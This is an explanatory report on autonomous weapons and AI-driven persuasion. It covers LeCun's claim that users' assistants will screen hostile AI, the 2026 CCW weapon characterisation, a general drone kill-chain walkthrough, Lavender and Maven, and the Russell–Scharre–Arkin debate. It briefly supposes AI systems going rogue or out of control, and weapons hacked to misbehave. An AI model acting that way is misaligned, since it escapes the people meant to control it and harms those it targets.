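# Autonomous weapons, hostile AI persuasion and the arms race between AI assistants

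## The question and the terms it uses

People and states can use AI systems against one another, and AI researchers disagree about what happens when they do. The discussion is mostly about autonomous weapons and hostile persuasion. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack a target without further action by a human operator. In hostile persuasion, one party uses AI to change what people believe or do, benefiting itself and harming them. Some researchers expect defensive AI to keep pace with such threats. Others expect an arms race, in which each side builds up because the other does and neither ends up safer.

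Much of the disagreement appears in four minutes of a podcast from March 2024. The host, Lex Fridman, asked Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, to imagine an AI system that could convince anyone of anything. Fridman said he could see governments using it as a weapon, and he wondered whether it had any parallel to nuclear weapons. LeCun said no. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he gives the example of Vladimir Putin using such a system on every American voter. The system would be talking to each voter's AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would filter out the message like spam before the voter saw it. LeCun expected "a cat and mouse game" in which every advance meets a countermeasure.

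Fridman pressed the nuclear comparison, saying that it mattered who got the bomb first and that the world would look different if Hitler or Stalin had. LeCun did not think any one group would get a similar lead in AI. He expected continuous progress, with breakthroughs spreading quickly between companies, partly because engineers change jobs and partly because rivals work to reproduce what they know is possible. His example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which by his account others reproduced within three months. A few minutes earlier he had said that AI could also defend against AI systems that go out of control: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". His claim that AI in enough hands protects people from AI therefore covers more than propaganda. It assumes, among other things, that the person under attack has an assistant as capable as the attacker's system.

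### Why weapons and persuasion come up together

A drone that picks its own target and a chatbot that talks someone into a bad vote both let one party act against many people cheaply, though they have little in common as machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey from the French Center for AI Safety, puts autonomous weapons and large-scale disinformation campaigns in the same category, misuse. Misuse here means harm that a person intends, using an AI system that may be working exactly as designed. According to the survey, these risks have a common cause: AI removes old bottlenecks, so one motivated actor could do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money.

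People are the bottleneck for both weapons and persuasion. A remotely piloted aircraft needs a pilot, and a propaganda office needs staff who can write and hold a conversation in the reader's language. If software does the pilot's or writer's job, its owner can run as many copies as they can pay for. An extra drone still costs much more than an extra conversation, because somebody has to manufacture the drone and get it near its target, while the conversation needs only computing time.

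Not every survey covers autonomous weapons and AI persuasion together. The chapter on malicious use in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a heading for influence and manipulation, alongside others for crime, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, but none for autonomous weapons. This is probably because the report covers general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots.

The better reason to treat weapons and persuasion together is that people propose the same two remedies for both. One is defensive AI, such as a system that shoots down drones or an assistant that screens messages. The other is limits, set by a treaty, a national law or a company's rules about what it will sell and to whom. A government can try both, but someone who is confident in the defence has less reason to accept the limits, which is why LeCun's answer to Fridman matters for policy.

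LeCun's answer also fits persuasion much better than it fits weapons. A spam filter works because a message has to pass through it to reach anyone, but a drone meets an obstacle on the way to its target only if somebody has already paid for one and built it in the right place. LeCun was answering a question about persuasion, so people who apply the spam-filter comparison to the battlefield need a separate argument for it.

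### Language models and open weights

The systems on both sides of LeCun's example would today be language models, or products that contain one. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. As LeCun explains earlier in the same interview, engineers take a very large body of text, hide some of the words, and train a neural network (a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers) to fill them in. If they give the network only the words to the left of the gap, it learns to predict the next word.

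A language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. After "the parcel could not be", a well-trained model will give "delivered" a high probability and "sung" a very low one. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the procedure on the longer text, whether it is generating a fraudulent email or a warning about one.

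After this training, a model only continues text. Developers then collect examples of good answers to the questions people are likely to ask and train the model further on those. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, an annotated selection on the forum LessWrong, reproduces LeCun's description of this step. He was unimpressed by the result, telling Fridman that language models "certainly can't plan" and that he expected human-level AI to need a different design. Companies now sell products built on language models that carry out tasks with many steps, so that judgement now looks wrong. But his argument about assistants does not depend on it and, if anything, requires assistants to be good. They have become much better since he made the argument.

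*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates an AI model from an AI system. The model is the engine, and the system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a user interface or a filter that blocks certain content. This distinction determines who can enforce a rule. A company that keeps its model on its own computers and sells access can filter the model's output and close a customer's account.

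Open-weight release gives that up. The weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone on the internet download, run and change the model without restriction. Meta did this with Llama 2. LeCun, one of the best-known advocates of the practice, calls it open source, as many people do. His argument is political. If everyone deals with the digital world through AI, he argues, a handful of companies with closed systems would control what everyone reads, which he considers a much bigger danger than anything else people fear from AI. He wants many groups to be able to build assistants that reflect their own languages, opinions and values.

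Propagandists can download an open model too. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model has open weights. Open release therefore strengthens both sides in LeCun's game of cat and mouse, since no company can turn citizens' assistants against them or switch off an attacker's system.

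### Agents and assistants

An AI agent is an AI that takes actions as well as answering questions. The Singapore document defines it as an AI that can plan how to reach a goal, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and affect its surroundings, for instance by creating files, taking actions on the web or delegating work to other agents. It does this with little or no human oversight. The definition does not specify whose goals the agent pursues.

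An AI assistant is an AI system that reads, filters, answers and negotiates on behalf of one user. Most products called AI assistants do only part of this. In late 2026, the closest products to what LeCun describes are agents that companies sell to the general public, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts its user lets it access. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot keeps working after the user closes the app, and that OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses.

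OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what the company thinks people want from such an assistant. In one, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another, a Dot catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. The assistant takes its user's side against somebody else in these small errands, but none of the household examples has a Dot screening everything that reaches its user, which is the job LeCun had in mind.

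Forlini also reports that Dots need a lot of computing power, and that in November OpenAI began routing their tasks to models that use less of it than GPT-6 Astra, its top model at the time. That is sensible for a $20 subscription, but it bears on LeCun's "at least as smart" because a person's assistant may not be running on the best model its maker can build, and an attacker with a large budget need not economise in the same way.

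How many people have an AI assistant depends on what counts. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google's Gemini passed a billion monthly users in August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*, and Meta had claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI by May 2025. These are the companies' own counts, and they overlap because many people use more than one product. Outside estimates can be lower. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million.

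ChatGPT's users are also spread widely. More than half of its active users mainly write in a language other than English, and relative growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). This gives some support to LeCun's expectation that assistants will be everywhere. Fewer users have a Dot, an agent that can act for them, because OpenAI offers Dots only on paid plans. ChatGPT has a little over 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve of its weekly users, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). So roughly nine in ten ChatGPT users have a chatbot to answer their questions but no Dot to act for them.

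### Three meanings of "AI arms race"

People use the phrase "AI arms race" for rivalries between states, between companies and between AI assistants, often switching between these meanings within a paragraph.

The oldest sense of "arms race" is a competition between states to build weapons, and it is the only sense that involves literal arms. A government that expects its rival to field autonomous weapons has a reason to field its own, and the rival can reason the same way.

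Companies compete to build models and to sell what they make with them. Forlini describes the wider release of Dots as a move in OpenAI's fight with Meta. Customers have gained from that fight, since the cheapest plan that includes Dots went from $100 a month to $20 in about nine weeks. But Grey and Segerie warn that competition also presses developers to deploy systems before testing them properly. They therefore list race dynamics among their "risk amplifiers", conditions that make every other risk more likely and more severe. OpenAI projects that it will burn through $45 billion this year, according to a report in The Information that Forlini cites, and a company in that position has strong reasons to release products.

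Assistants compete when their users want opposite things. A Dot looking for a cheaper internet contract may soon have to deal with an agent whose task is to keep the customer paying. A voter's assistant and Putin's persuader compete in the same way, with more at stake. This race can start without any government or company intending it, because it needs only two people in conflict, each with software acting for them.

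The rivalries affect one another. LeCun told Fridman that governments and armed forces are "way behind" in AI and that advances will come from industry. If he is right, competition between companies determines how fast the other two rivalries advance, because a model that improves an assistant can also improve a propaganda operation or a weapon. But evidence about one rivalry does not apply to the others. For example, the success of email filters is little evidence of whether two armies with autonomous weapons would deter each other.

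LeCun finds the rivalry between assistants reassuring. When Fridman restated it as a race in which nobody is ever far ahead, LeCun answered that this was "the history of the world". The LessWrong selection lists the main points on which he differs from the forum's typical reader, including his belief that AI systems will hold one another in check and that none will gain a decisive advantage. Others see danger in this rivalry. Grey and Segerie mention harms that arise when AI systems interact in unexpected ways, which could happen even if every assistant is loyal to its user. One commenter under the LessWrong post asked how LeCun means to keep guardrails on open systems, which is a fair question because an attacker can download one.

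A contest that ends in balance can also do a lot of damage first. LeCun gives an example when he compares the spread of AI assistants to the invention of the printing press, which he says brought the Enlightenment but also two hundred years of religious conflict in Europe. He does not think anyone today would call the press a mistake overall.

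## What an autonomous weapon is, and what armies use now

In September 2026, after more than a decade of talks, governments agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon. The talks were held under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The description is not binding, and the chair of the talks called it only a "working characterization". But diplomats rewrote it several times before all of them accepted it, and their changes show which weapons are hard to classify.

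### The characterisation agreed in Geneva

Paragraph 25 of the final report of the CCW's expert group (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and to do so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls this wording a mixed success.

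Roughly, identifying a target means working out what an object is, for instance that a shape in a camera image is a tank. Selecting means choosing this tank as the one to attack. Engaging means using force against it, by firing at it or flying into it. Selection matters most. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Machines*, calls the capacity to select without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. Many older weapons can engage on their own. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers itself into an aircraft that a pilot chose.

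Delegates disputed the word "identify" at a session in September 2025, according to Varella (2025), who covered it for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The chair restored the word in the December 2025 draft, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A system must be capable of everything on the list to be in the category, so each verb narrows it. A weapon that reacts to a stimulus without identifying its cause may not qualify.

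The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), also added a sub-paragraph under which a system stays within the characterisation even if a human operator sets its target parameters. The reason is that somebody gives every weapon its instructions, such as telling a drone to look for tanks in a certain valley before noon. If that counted as selecting the target, no weapon would be autonomous.

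The final version draws a finer distinction. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, read out how delegations understood the text before the group adopted it. A system that chooses targets from a class people have given it is still an autonomous weapon. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. An instruction to attack "any tank in this valley" therefore leaves the selection to the machine, but "the six tanks at that crossroads" arguably does not, even if software decides which of the six to hit.

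In den Bosch also recorded that a system is classified by what it can do, whatever its purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and did not adopt them. A drone that can kill a radar's crew therefore stays in the category even if its manufacturer says it is for destroying radars.

Sari worries most about the words "operating together". In the December draft, the weapons and components had to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. That would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch told delegates that the new words mean much the same, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program somewhere else may check it, and whichever weapon is closest may fire, with the roles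 changing from one attack to the next. Read literally, the characterisation could cover any part of the network capable of contributing. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, so they might then have to review things that are not weapons.

### The American and Red Cross definitions

The US military has had its own definition since 2012. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that an operator has to be a person, so a supervising program does not count as one.

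The directive separately defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives "fire and forget" missiles as an example. According to the text that Scharre (2023) annotated, the directive is broader than the CCW text in that it covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, so a weapon that stops a vehicle without hurting anyone can still count as autonomous.

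American officials also classify a weapon by how people use it. In their example, a missile that can recognise enemy tanks is semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at one particular tank, but autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and attack whichever tank it finds. Under the CCW's capability test, the missile would seem to qualify as autonomous either way. Yet the exception for a specific group of targets depends on use, because it turns on what the people planning the attack did. Paragraph 25 does not settle whether capability or use takes priority, and a lawyer could argue for either.

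The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. As the ICRC explained in 2021, a person activates the weapon, which later strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The person does not choose the specific target or know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The ICRC promotes international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm.

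That definition omits "identify" and puts more weight on what the user knows. The user's knowledge matters because the law's duties fall on people, and a commander who does not know what a weapon will hit can hardly judge how many civilians it will harm. A broad definition need not mean a broad ban. In a working paper for the CCW's final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature.

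### In, on and out of the loop

Human control can also be described by a person's place in relation to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition that places the robot "under the oversight of a human operator who can override" it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon acts without human input.

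A supervisor on the loop can intervene only with a working radio link and enough time to use it. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three and a half seconds, so the supervisor of a system that shoots down missiles may have only a few seconds to object. If an enemy jams the link to a drone, nobody can supervise it unless its software makes it turn back.

A person in the loop can fail too. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, refers to Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. A person gave the order to fire. The ship's computers had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but some of the crew, in the middle of a surface battle, believed it was descending towards them.

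States do not agree on how much human control is enough. When Turkey joined the consensus on the CCW text, it stated for the record that references to control and judgement do not require constant, direct human control at every phase. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form, according to its delegate's remarks transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

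### One drone strike, step by step

Suppose a small drone with an explosive charge is looking for military trucks behind a front line. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* (2023) explains that military engineers call the sequence from finding a target to attacking it a kill chain, because an interruption at any stage can break it. Software can take over any stage, but some are much harder to automate than others.

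At launch, a person sets the search area, the time limit and the kind of target. The drone can navigate by satellite. If somebody jams the signal, it can estimate its position from its motion sensors or by comparing the ground below with stored images. The search is simple to automate because the drone just flies back and forth over the area until it finds something or its battery runs low.

Detection means noticing that part of an image may contain an object of interest. A neural network on the drone's computer examines each video frame and draws boxes around likely vehicles. To build the system, engineers need a computer light enough for the drone to carry and many labelled pictures taken from the right height and in the right weather.

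Classification means deciding what is in the box, and errors here are the most dangerous. The network gives each category a score, and the software accepts a category if its score passes a threshold. Suppose the drone flies over 10 military trucks and 500 civilian ones. If the network recognises 90% of the military trucks and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military, it will flag 9 military trucks and 10 civilian ones. More than half of the trucks it flags would be civilian, although it classifies about 98% of all the trucks correctly. A higher threshold would reduce these mistakes, but the drone would miss more real targets.

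The next step is to choose which truck to attack. For a person to choose, the drone has to send back video and wait for an answer, whereas software needs only a rule such as "take the highest score", which a programmer can write in one line. The legally decisive step is therefore the easiest one to automate, once a drone can detect and classify on board. Two drones with the same parts may differ only in a software setting that makes one of them wait for a person's approval before attacking.

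In terminal guidance, the drone steers itself through the last stretch of its flight. Its software follows a patch of the camera image from frame to frame and adjusts the motors to keep the patch in the centre. The software can do this without identifying the object as, say, a truck. Terminal guidance helps because the radio link often fails when a drone drops low behind trees or buildings, or comes near a jammer. A fuse sets off the charge on contact or at a set distance from the target.

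Under the American directive, a weapon can use software for nearly all of this and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as a person selected the target. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces such autonomous functions in American weapons back eight decades.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five kinds of weapon or software, on a plain reading of each text.

| Case | CCW characterisation | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC definition |
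|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine with a pressure plate | Doubtful | Outside the directive | Autonomous, in a rudimentary way |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Autonomous | Autonomous, with a supervisor | Autonomous |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Drone that steers itself to a target an operator has locked | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
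| Software target list that a person approves | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

The definitions differ most on landmines. A mine meets the ICRC's test because nobody chooses the victim or the moment it explodes. But a pressure plate cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, so it is a stretch to say that it identifies a target. The US directive leaves mines out. Some newer anti-tank mines detect the sound of a tank before they attack, and the word "identify" fits them better.

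A close-in gun is a ship's last defence against missiles. Once the crew has switched on its automatic mode, the American Phalanx finds incoming objects by radar, assesses whether they are threats, and fires without further orders. Its usual targets are uncrewed, but it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft, so the CCW's condition about loss of life probably does not exclude it. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a similar mode, and few people campaign against them. These systems protect a small area for a short time, and their targets are almost always missiles.

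A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the last century, detects radar signals and attacks their source. Its users set the parameters by choosing the area and the types of radar, but the munition picks the individual radar, so it still counts as an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon therefore need not contain modern AI. The Harpy can recognise a radar by its signal without a neural network.

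All three texts treat the locked-on drone as a weapon under human control, because a person chose the target. The drone is harder to classify if it loses the target truck behind a building, sees a similar truck come out on the other side, and follows that one, which no person selected. If the software can do this, a lawyer could argue that the drone is capable of selecting targets and belongs in the CCW's category.

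Older missiles raise the same problem. CNAS describes an American design from before the current wave of AI, in which a missile would carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of armoured vehicles, where each would find and attack a vehicle. The weapon is semi-autonomous in American terms because a person would choose the group, even though the submunitions would choose the individual vehicles. In den Bosch's example of a particular formation suggests the same answer under the CCW text.

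### Software that proposes targets

The last case in the table is a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. It falls outside all three definitions, but it may affect more attacks than any autonomous weapon.

The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about it. By their account, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants, and at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects. An officer would spend about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mostly to check that the target was male. The officers said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI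 to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

If the officers are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, and one officer working 40-hour weeks could have approved the entire list in just over five weeks. A person was in the loop each time, but 20 seconds is too short to find out whether the software is wrong about someone, so the approval was little more than a formality. The definitions don't account for this because they cover who makes the selection but not how well it is made.

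The American counterpart, Maven, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to have software look through drone video. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, a product of the company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map and points out possible targets. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg in 2024 that such software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. During the war with Iran in March 2026, the head of that command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that American forces were using AI tools to sort through data and that people made the final decisions about what to shoot. His statement publicly confirmed AI-assisted targeting but gave no indication that any weapon selected its own targets.

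European armies want faster targeting as well. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026 by the British defence institute RUSI, recommends that they change their procedures and delegate more authority, since new technology alone will not be enough. It also recommends keeping strong legal and ethical safeguards as automation speeds up targeting. Delegation and safeguards can conflict, because an army that approves ten times as many targets a day must either use many more people to check them or check each one less.

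### The record in Ukraine, Sudan and elsewhere

Some autonomous weapons, such as close-in guns and radar-hunting munitions, have been in service for decades. The weapon most people have in mind, a drone that roams and picks out people or vehicles by itself, is still uncommon as far as anyone has shown. Two news agency reports from late 2026 that seem to disagree can therefore both be right. Agence France-Presse reported that countries are already using weapons capable of selecting and attacking targets without human intervention (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The Associated Press reported in November that widespread rollout had not happened (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

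In Ukraine, the common form of autonomy is terminal guidance, in which the operator locks onto a target and the drone flies the rest of the way itself. Jamming has pushed both armies towards drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their operator. Terminal guidance does not meet any of the three definitions of an autonomous weapon.

Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 went somewhat further. The Ukrainian security service said that operators flew the drones, but that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route to their targets. The planners had chosen the airfields and the aircraft in advance, so by In den Bosch's explanation, the parked bombers seem to be a specific group of targets that people had determined themselves.

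The strongest claim of autonomous target selection in this war concerns a Russian drone, the V2U. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the drone could search for and select targets on its own, using a small Nvidia computer. The agency serves one side in the war, but its description of what the drone could do is credible because the parts are ordinary and current software could do the task. The description does not establish that a V2U chose its own target in any particular attack.

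By March 2026, news outlets had reported that forces had used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. "Semi-autonomous" implies that people still selected the targets, so these reports are not evidence that the weapons chose targets on their own.

A claim from Libya shows how hard such evidence is to get. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating fighters, and described it as programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. The panel did not report that the drone had killed anyone while operating by itself, though many newspapers took this as the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone. Investigators can learn from wreckage which computer a drone carried, but to find out whether a person chose the target, they usually need the software settings or flight records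 from that day, and the army that launched the drone has little reason to share them.

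## The case AI researchers make against autonomous weapons, and the replies

In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Russell teaches computer science at Berkeley and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Walsh is an AI researcher in Sydney. The letter contains several of the arguments that AI researchers still make, some in only half a sentence.

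### The 2015 letter and its prediction

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicts that autonomous weapons will be feasible "within years, not decades". It argues that if any major military power pushes ahead with them, an arms race is virtually inevitable, and the weapons will end up as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It reasons that because they don't need the expensive, hard-to-get materials that nuclear weapons do, every significant army could mass-produce them, and terrorists, warlords and dictators would sooner or later buy them on the black market.

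The signatories listed in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015) include Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A copy on the website Ecohustler also lists Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on neural networks. In *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the think tank that hosts the letter, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories in the first days. A later copy from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 2,981 researchers and 17,190 other people, who needed no expertise to sign and included Stephen Hawking and the actress Talulah Riley.

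Nine years after he signed, LeCun told Lex Fridman that every advance in AI would meet a countermeasure. That answer was about persuasion, so it does not necessarily conflict with his signature.

In 2017, a group of 116 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote a second letter, addressed to the member states of the CCW. The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) names Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman among the signatories, and notes that the press release asked for a ban while the letter was more cautious. Bengio signed this letter too. The founders warned of weapons that despots and terrorists would use against innocent people, and of "weapons hacked to behave in undesirable ways", according to the copy published by the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen. Bengio, Hinton and three other Canadian experts also wrote to their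 prime minister to ask for a ban, the University of Ottawa announced.

The prediction about cost has held up well. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how Ukraine's military uses targeting models with a few million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models. These run on small Nvidia computers roughly 14 times less powerful than one of the company's data-centre chips, and Ukraine deploys them at scale. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 24 models of loitering munition across 16 countries.

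The prediction that autonomous weapons would be everywhere has not come true so far. Cheap drones are everywhere on the Ukrainian front, but people still fly most of them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that most of the weapons in use in Ukraine are not fully autonomous. He says of fully autonomous weapons, "These are coming, but not here today."

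Tegmark disagrees, stating in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that such weapons "are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors". An opinion piece, Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), likewise describes a Russian drone choosing its own target. Either claim could be true, but Tegmark cites no incident that would add to the limited evidence from Ukraine and Libya.

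### One operator and a million weapons

Russell's main argument is that autonomous weapons would let a few people kill a great many. An attacker who wants to kill a hundred thousand people with rifles or remotely piloted drones must recruit, pay and command many people. Autonomous weapons need no supervision after launch, so one operator can launch as many as they can afford. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, Russell said a shipping container could hold a million small lethal drones, and concluded that these would be weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they would leave buildings standing and could pick out victims by age, sex or uniform.

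The short film *Slaughterbots*, which Russell and the Future of Life Institute released in 2017, dramatises this. Swarms of palm-sized drones, each with a face-recognition camera and a few grams of explosive, hunt down politicians and then students who have shared a particular video. Campaigners have used the title as a name for autonomous weapons since.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, replied to the film in *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He found its assumptions questionable at best. The plot depends on governments mass-producing tiny drones for mass killing and then failing to keep them from terrorists, on terrorists being able to run a large coordinated attack, and on the public having no defence. Small drones have short ranges, and even a net can stop one.

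Scharre's reply is stronger for attacks by terrorists than for attacks by states. A million drones at $100 each would cost $100 million, which a large army could easily afford but nearly every terrorist group could not. If nets, jamming and flat batteries stopped nine out of ten, 100,000 would still arrive. However, nobody has shown that they can launch and coordinate anything like a million drones. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that 10,000 drones finding targets independently are very different from 10,000 working together, and that Ukraine's drones mostly do neither.

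Cheap weapons can also help the side that most people would want to win. Scharre's example is Ukraine's sea drones, which cost a few tens of millions of dollars in total and sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. This doesn't refute Russell's point that the number of operators no longer limits the number of attacks. A rule that a person must choose each target would restore that limit, provided the person spends long enough on each one to make a real decision.

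### Mistaken targets

Target-classification software learns from labelled examples, and it works better on new images the more they resemble those examples. Scharre told Rodriguez that AI systems often perform quite badly outside their training data. Armies fight in smoke and snow, among captured trucks and farmers carrying tools, and the enemy has good reason to look different from the training images.

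As with the trucks in the earlier example, even a very accurate classifier can select many civilians. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, 1% of them are combatants, and the classifier is right 99% of the time about both groups. It selects 99 of the 100 combatants and 1% of the 9,900 civilians, which is another 99 people, so half of those it selects are civilians.

In general, if *p* is the share of combatants and *a* is the classifier's accuracy for both groups, the share of selected people who are combatants is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). At a front line where half the people are combatants, 99% of the people the same classifier selected would be combatants. A manufacturer's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to anyone who doesn't know where the army will send the weapon.

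The result is also very sensitive to unfamiliar conditions. If dust or local clothing reduces the classifier's accuracy on civilians from 99% to 95%, it selects 495 civilians and 99 combatants, or five civilians for every combatant. For civilians to make up no more than one in ten of the people selected, it could misjudge at most 11 of the town's 9,900 civilians.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known reply in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He compared robots with real soldiers, who shoot because they are frightened, exhausted or angry about a dead friend. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait for certainty before firing. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each intended attack against the laws of war and blocks those that break them. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, adds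 that robots may report their actions more openly than soldiers do. It cites research in which as many as 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines were unwilling to report a comrade who had hurt or killed an innocent person.

Arkin is right that the comparison with soldiers matters. If soldiers in the same town were right only 97% of the time, they would select 297 civilians and 97 combatants, and the machine would select fewer civilians and more combatants than they did. But an ethical governor can apply the rules only to the classifier's output, so if the classifier mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the governor will allow the attack.

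The United States made a related argument in a 2018 working paper for the CCW, which said that autonomous functions can reduce civilian deaths, for example by guiding munitions more accurately or making them deactivate if they miss. That is a good reply to the worry about bombs landing in the wrong place, but it doesn't help someone whom the software has mistaken for a combatant, and greater accuracy can make that mistake more deadly.

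Unlike a nervous soldier's mistake, a software fault can make every drone with the same classifier misjudge a situation in the same way at the same time. Scharre mentions that American Patriot batteries, which have automated modes, caused a couple of friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Testing can find many such faults before a war, but it is worse at finding those that only the enemy's behaviour triggers.

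### Who answers for a death

A court can try a soldier who murders a civilian, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there may be nobody to try when an autonomous weapon kills one. The programmer may have warned that the system would sometimes choose badly, and the commander could not predict what it would choose. A court cannot meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that if a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, using such weapons is unethical.

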